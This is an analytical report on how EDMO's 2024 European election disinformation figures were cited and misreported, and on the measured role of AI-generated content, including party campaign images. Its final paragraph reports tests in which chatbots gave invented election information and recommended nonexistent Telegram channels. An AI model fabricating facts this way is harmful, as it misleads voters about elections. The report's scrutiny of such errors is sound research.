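Journalists and EU institutions cited EDMO's 15% figure more often than its 4% figure for AI-generated content. Several of them reported the 15%, which is a share of fact-checking articles, as a record level of disinformation. Other research on the 2024 elections also found that few false claims involved AI-generated content. But investigators who looked at the parties' own campaign posts found AI images, most of which a count of false claims would miss.

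### How a percentage became a record

In brief no. 36, EDMO wrote that EU-related disinformation made up 15% of the disinformation its members had detected, the highest level in the 13 months of dedicated monitoring that began in May 2023.

Some journalists kept these qualifications. The news site Eunews reported April's 11% as a share of "total detected disinformation" and quoted EDMO on when the monitoring began. Others dropped them. For example, Index on Censorship's *Has Russian disinformation caused Europe's lurch to the right* (2024) puts EU-related disinformation "at its highest ever level in May 2024". It also credits 34 fact-checking organisations with showing that the Pravda network had spread to at least 19 EU countries. That finding came from a separate EDMO investigation, and 34 is the number of organisations that answered the May questionnaire, so the article may have confused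 the investigation with the questionnaire.

The wording drifted furthest in October 2024, when one account relied on another:

- The European Commission's *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024), a memo for national election authorities, gave 15% as the EU-related share of disinformation detected "on online platforms".
- Politico reported on the memo. According to Fakti's *European Parliament elections withstood waves of disinformation* (2024), a Bulgarian summary of that report, EDMO had recorded the highest level of EU-related disinformation on online platforms in May.
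- The Gaze's *EU Records Highest Ever Level of Disinformation Related to EU Elections*, which also drew on Politico, turned this into a record for disinformation about the elections.

The last step matters most, because EDMO's EU topic covered much more than the elections. The phrase "on online platforms" is a smaller addition that also isn't in the brief, and fact-checkers also check what politicians say on television and in newspapers. The headlines have some support, since 250 articles about the EU was probably a record number as well as a record share, but it was a record only for fact-checking.

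In July, the news agency Agence Europe made different errors when it covered a post-election report by the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national authorities that enforce the EU's Digital Services Act. Stieffatre's article, *European elections avoided pitfall of massive online disinformation, according to EDPB report*, attributed the report to the European Data Protection Board, a different body. The article also called the 15% "election-related" and compared it with 11% "at the start of the year". The 11% was April's figure, and January's was 5%, so the article made the rise look much smaller than the one EDMO recorded.

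Journalists and CEDMO, one of EDMO's own hubs, both described the figure loosely. CEDMO wrote of a "dramatic increase in the amount of EU-related disinformation circulating", which the questionnaire could not have measured.

### Did the false stories come from abroad?

EDMO names The New York Times, The Guardian and Euronews among the media that quoted its election findings. On 5 June, Euronews (2024) began an article on interference by stating that "EU-related misinformation by foreign actors is surging to its highest-ever levels". It then cited the 15% figure as its evidence.

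EDMO did not count who made or spread the false stories. One of its examples for May was the claim that Ursula von der Leyen was "not elected by anyone", which the linked fact-check attributes to the French politician Nicolas Dupont-Aignan. In the same brief, EDMO noted that politicians had sometimes used exaggerated claims about the EU's migration pact in their campaigns.

Other evidence suggests that a large share of the disinformation was domestic. Meta told the European Commission that most of the election threats it found on its services were domestic. In his op-ed after the vote, Canetta wrote that foreign interference had contributed "in some cases", while internal actors had "almost always" taken up the same topics. *Spreading False Content in Political Campaigns* (Casero-Ripollés, Alonso-Muñoz and Moret-Soler, 2025) found that 31.7% of the 278 fact-checks it analysed dealt with statements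 by politicians or EU officials.

In a separate count, the EU's diplomatic service detected 42 incidents linked to Russia, with a peak between 6 and 9 June, according to the European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025). But an incident can involve hundreds of posts or a single hacked website, so we cannot infer from this count how many of EDMO's 250 articles dealt with Russian material. The EU institutions were more careful in their joint press release before the vote, which cites EDMO on disinformation actors "from inside and outside the EU" without giving a percentage.

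### The AI share got less attention

The Commission's memo and its 2025 report both state, in almost the same sentence, that AI-generated content made up around 4% of "fact-checked disinformation" in the weeks before the vote and 5% in the months before. Both specify what the percentages are shares of, which many accounts of the 15% figure leave out. The 2025 report leaves it out too when it states that EU-related disinformation "increased from 5% in January to 15% in May 2024".

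The Commission's wording has small flaws. It describes the AI share as constant, although EDMO reported a slight decrease in May, and "5% in the months before" leaves out January, when the share was 4%. Both documents also credit the figure to the final report of EDMO's election Task Force, but the main findings of that report give only the EU-related share, while the AI share came from the monthly briefs.

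The AI share was probably reported less widely in part because EDMO put the EU in the headline of brief no. 36 and AI on a later page, and because a small, steady number makes a poor news story. Fakti reported the Commission's conclusion that AI had not been used "to a great extent", but not the 4% figure behind it.

Few researchers seem to have used the AI share either. Koch (2024), a thesis on Eurosceptic disinformation, used the briefs as a source of narratives. Even the chair of EDMO's executive board, looking back on the 2024 elections in *Propaganda and Disinformation*, warned of an AI "arms race" without mentioning how little AI content the network had found (Cesarini, 2025).

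### Other measures of the campaign

The Commission's memo includes one measure of the rise in EU content that does not depend on what fact-checkers chose to write about each month. The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an automated analysis of websites that fact-checkers and other experts had identified as frequent sources of false or misleading information. The sites come from 36 countries and publish in 24 languages. Their articles about the European elections peaked in the period from two weeks before the vote through the election days.

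That fits the increase in EDMO's count and makes it less likely that fact-checkers' attention explains the whole increase. It is not proof, because the Centre counted articles about the elections whether they were true or false, and almost any news site publishes more about an election as it approaches.

In a study for the Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of commitments by online platforms, only 5% of the disinformation posts sampled referred directly to civic and election integrity, compared with 16 to 17% each for medicine and war. This result and EDMO's 15% could easily both be right, because false stories about election integrity are only one part of EDMO's EU topic, and the study sampled social media posts while EDMO counted articles.

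The best comparison for the AI share is the study by Casero-Ripollés and colleagues. They searched the Elections24Check database for items from May and June 2024 that referred directly to the EU, and selected 278 items from 52 organisations, covering 20 countries. Two coders classified the items, partly by hand and partly with labels already in the database. They put three items (1.1%) in the "AI-generated" category.

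This comes close to the figure missing from EDMO's briefs, the AI share of false stories about the EU, and suggests that AI was even rarer in them than in disinformation generally. There are three reasons not to lean on it too heavily:

- The categories exclude one another. An item could be "AI-generated", "false", "partly false", "missing context", "satire" or "true", but a fabricated picture of a politician being arrested is both AI-generated and false. If a fact-checker had labelled it false, it would not be among the three.
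- Spain and Poland supplied 136 of the 278 items, so the result depends heavily on what fact-checkers in two countries found and uploaded.
- The database and EDMO's briefs draw on many of the same fact-checkers. If they were bad at spotting AI, both counts would be too low.

The study also concludes that the EU and its institutions were not at the core of the disinformation. This conflicts little with EDMO's findings, because every item in the sample already concerned the EU. The coders then sorted the items into narrower topics, the largest of which were election integrity (20.5%) and migration (12.9%). EDMO would probably have counted many of these items as EU-related.

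Technology companies also reported that AI had made little difference. According to the Commission's memo, Meta found that generative AI gave Russian operations "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains", and OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about the campaigns that used its models. Microsoft also judged the impact to be low, but the memo's source for this is a news story from 3 June, three days before voting began.

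These companies can see who is using an account and what they ask a model to write, which fact-checkers can't. They also sell the tools or run the platforms, so they have an interest in reporting that little went wrong. Their conclusions are about how much AI helped covert operations, so they support EDMO's general picture but cannot confirm the 4% figure.

### AI images in party campaigns

Investigators who started with political parties rather than false claims found more AI-generated content. DFRLab, Alliance4Europe and AI Forensics, three groups that study online manipulation, collected 131 cases of unlabelled AI-generated content that parties had shared on Instagram, X, Facebook, Telegram and VKontakte. The European Commission attributes these cases mainly to five national parties in France, Belgium and Italy. By comparison, EDMO's members published 136 articles about AI-generated content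 on all subjects in April and May combined.

Most of the material came from France's Rassemblement National and Italy's Lega, both on the far right. Many of the images showed EU flags and institutions. Others accompanied posts attacking President Macron and Valérie Hayer, a French member of the European Parliament who led the liberal Renew group. Separate reports described an AI-generated song that imitated Céline Dion and supported Rassemblement National.

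The Lega case shows that such images could reach a large audience. *Collaborative Defense* (Nazari, 2024) summarises an Alliance4Europe investigation of Matteo Salvini, the party's leader and Italy's transport minister. Salvini posted six unwatermarked AI-generated images on X and Facebook for a campaign called "More Italy, less Europe". One ran as an advertisement and reached 2 million users. According to the Commission's memo, Lega's AI advertisements reached an estimated 3 million Meta users in total.

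The images presented the EU as secretive and as an enemy of Italian farmers, Italian food and the traditional family. They also promoted the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing Europeans with migrants.

EDMO's count can easily miss campaign images like these. A fact-checker needs a claim that can be true or false, and an invented picture of a family under threat from Brussels may express only an opinion. Viewers may also see it as an illustration, like a cartoon on an election poster. A fact-checker could have checked the conspiracy theory, but might then have written about the theory and not about how Salvini made the picture. Even fact-checking each image separately might have added only six articles to the count.

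Labelling rules did little to prevent this. The European political parties, including Lega's European group, Identity and Democracy, had signed a voluntary code of conduct for the elections that included a commitment on AI content. But the code applied only to the European parties and to national parties that signed it themselves, and Lega had not. Nazari argues that future elections need stronger oversight or mandatory transparency rules for national parties.

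The parties' own accounts are little help in measuring how much they used AI. When the Commission surveyed almost 60 parties, most stated or implied that they had not used it in their campaign material. Only one, from the Netherlands, confirmed that it had used and labelled AI-generated content. Either the parties with the most AI images did not answer, or some answers were wrong.

None of this contradicts the 4%, because the investigators looked at party communication, not fact-checked falsehoods. We can't turn the 131 cases into a percentage, because the investigators didn't count how many posts the parties published overall. We also don't know whether AI changed the effect of Salvini's campaign, since a designer could have made similar pictures, though more slowly and at greater cost.

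### Reasons to think that AI mattered more

Before the vote, the Associated Press reported that Russia and others could use AI to "supercharge" their propaganda. Brussels Signal's *No evidence of major disinformation incidents during EU elections, Commission admits* (2024) presents the calm outcome as a challenge to such reports. But the Associated Press was describing a possibility, which one calm election does not disprove.

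A better objection to the low figures is that fact-checkers may have missed much of the AI content. Casero-Ripollés and colleagues think their own 1.1% could reflect a weak ability to detect AI rather than low use. As with EDMO's count, the problem is most serious for text. The Commission's memo identifies mass production of content, including in less widely spoken languages, as the most prominent risk from AI. EU officials make a similar argument in BusinessWorld, saying that generative AI lets foreign actors spread misinformation faster and more easily. The Russian operation Doppelgänger, for example, bought several OpenAI accounts to generate and edit material alongside its manual work.

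The memo also warns of the "liar's dividend", where politicians can dismiss genuine recordings as fake once people know that convincing fakes exist. A count of AI fakes would not include this harm, because the recordings are real. The concern is reasonable, but the memo gives no example from these elections.

The evidence about chatbots is firmer. Democracy Reporting International, a civil society organisation, and Correctiv, a German member of EDMO's fact-checking network, tested how Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT answered questions about the elections. All three failed to give accurate answers. Their errors included invented information, incorrect details about candidates and recommendations of Telegram channels that did not exist. The tests do not show how many voters asked such questions or believed the answers. But wrong answers in private conversations rarely reach fact-checkers,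 so there could have been many without raising EDMO's AI share above 4%.
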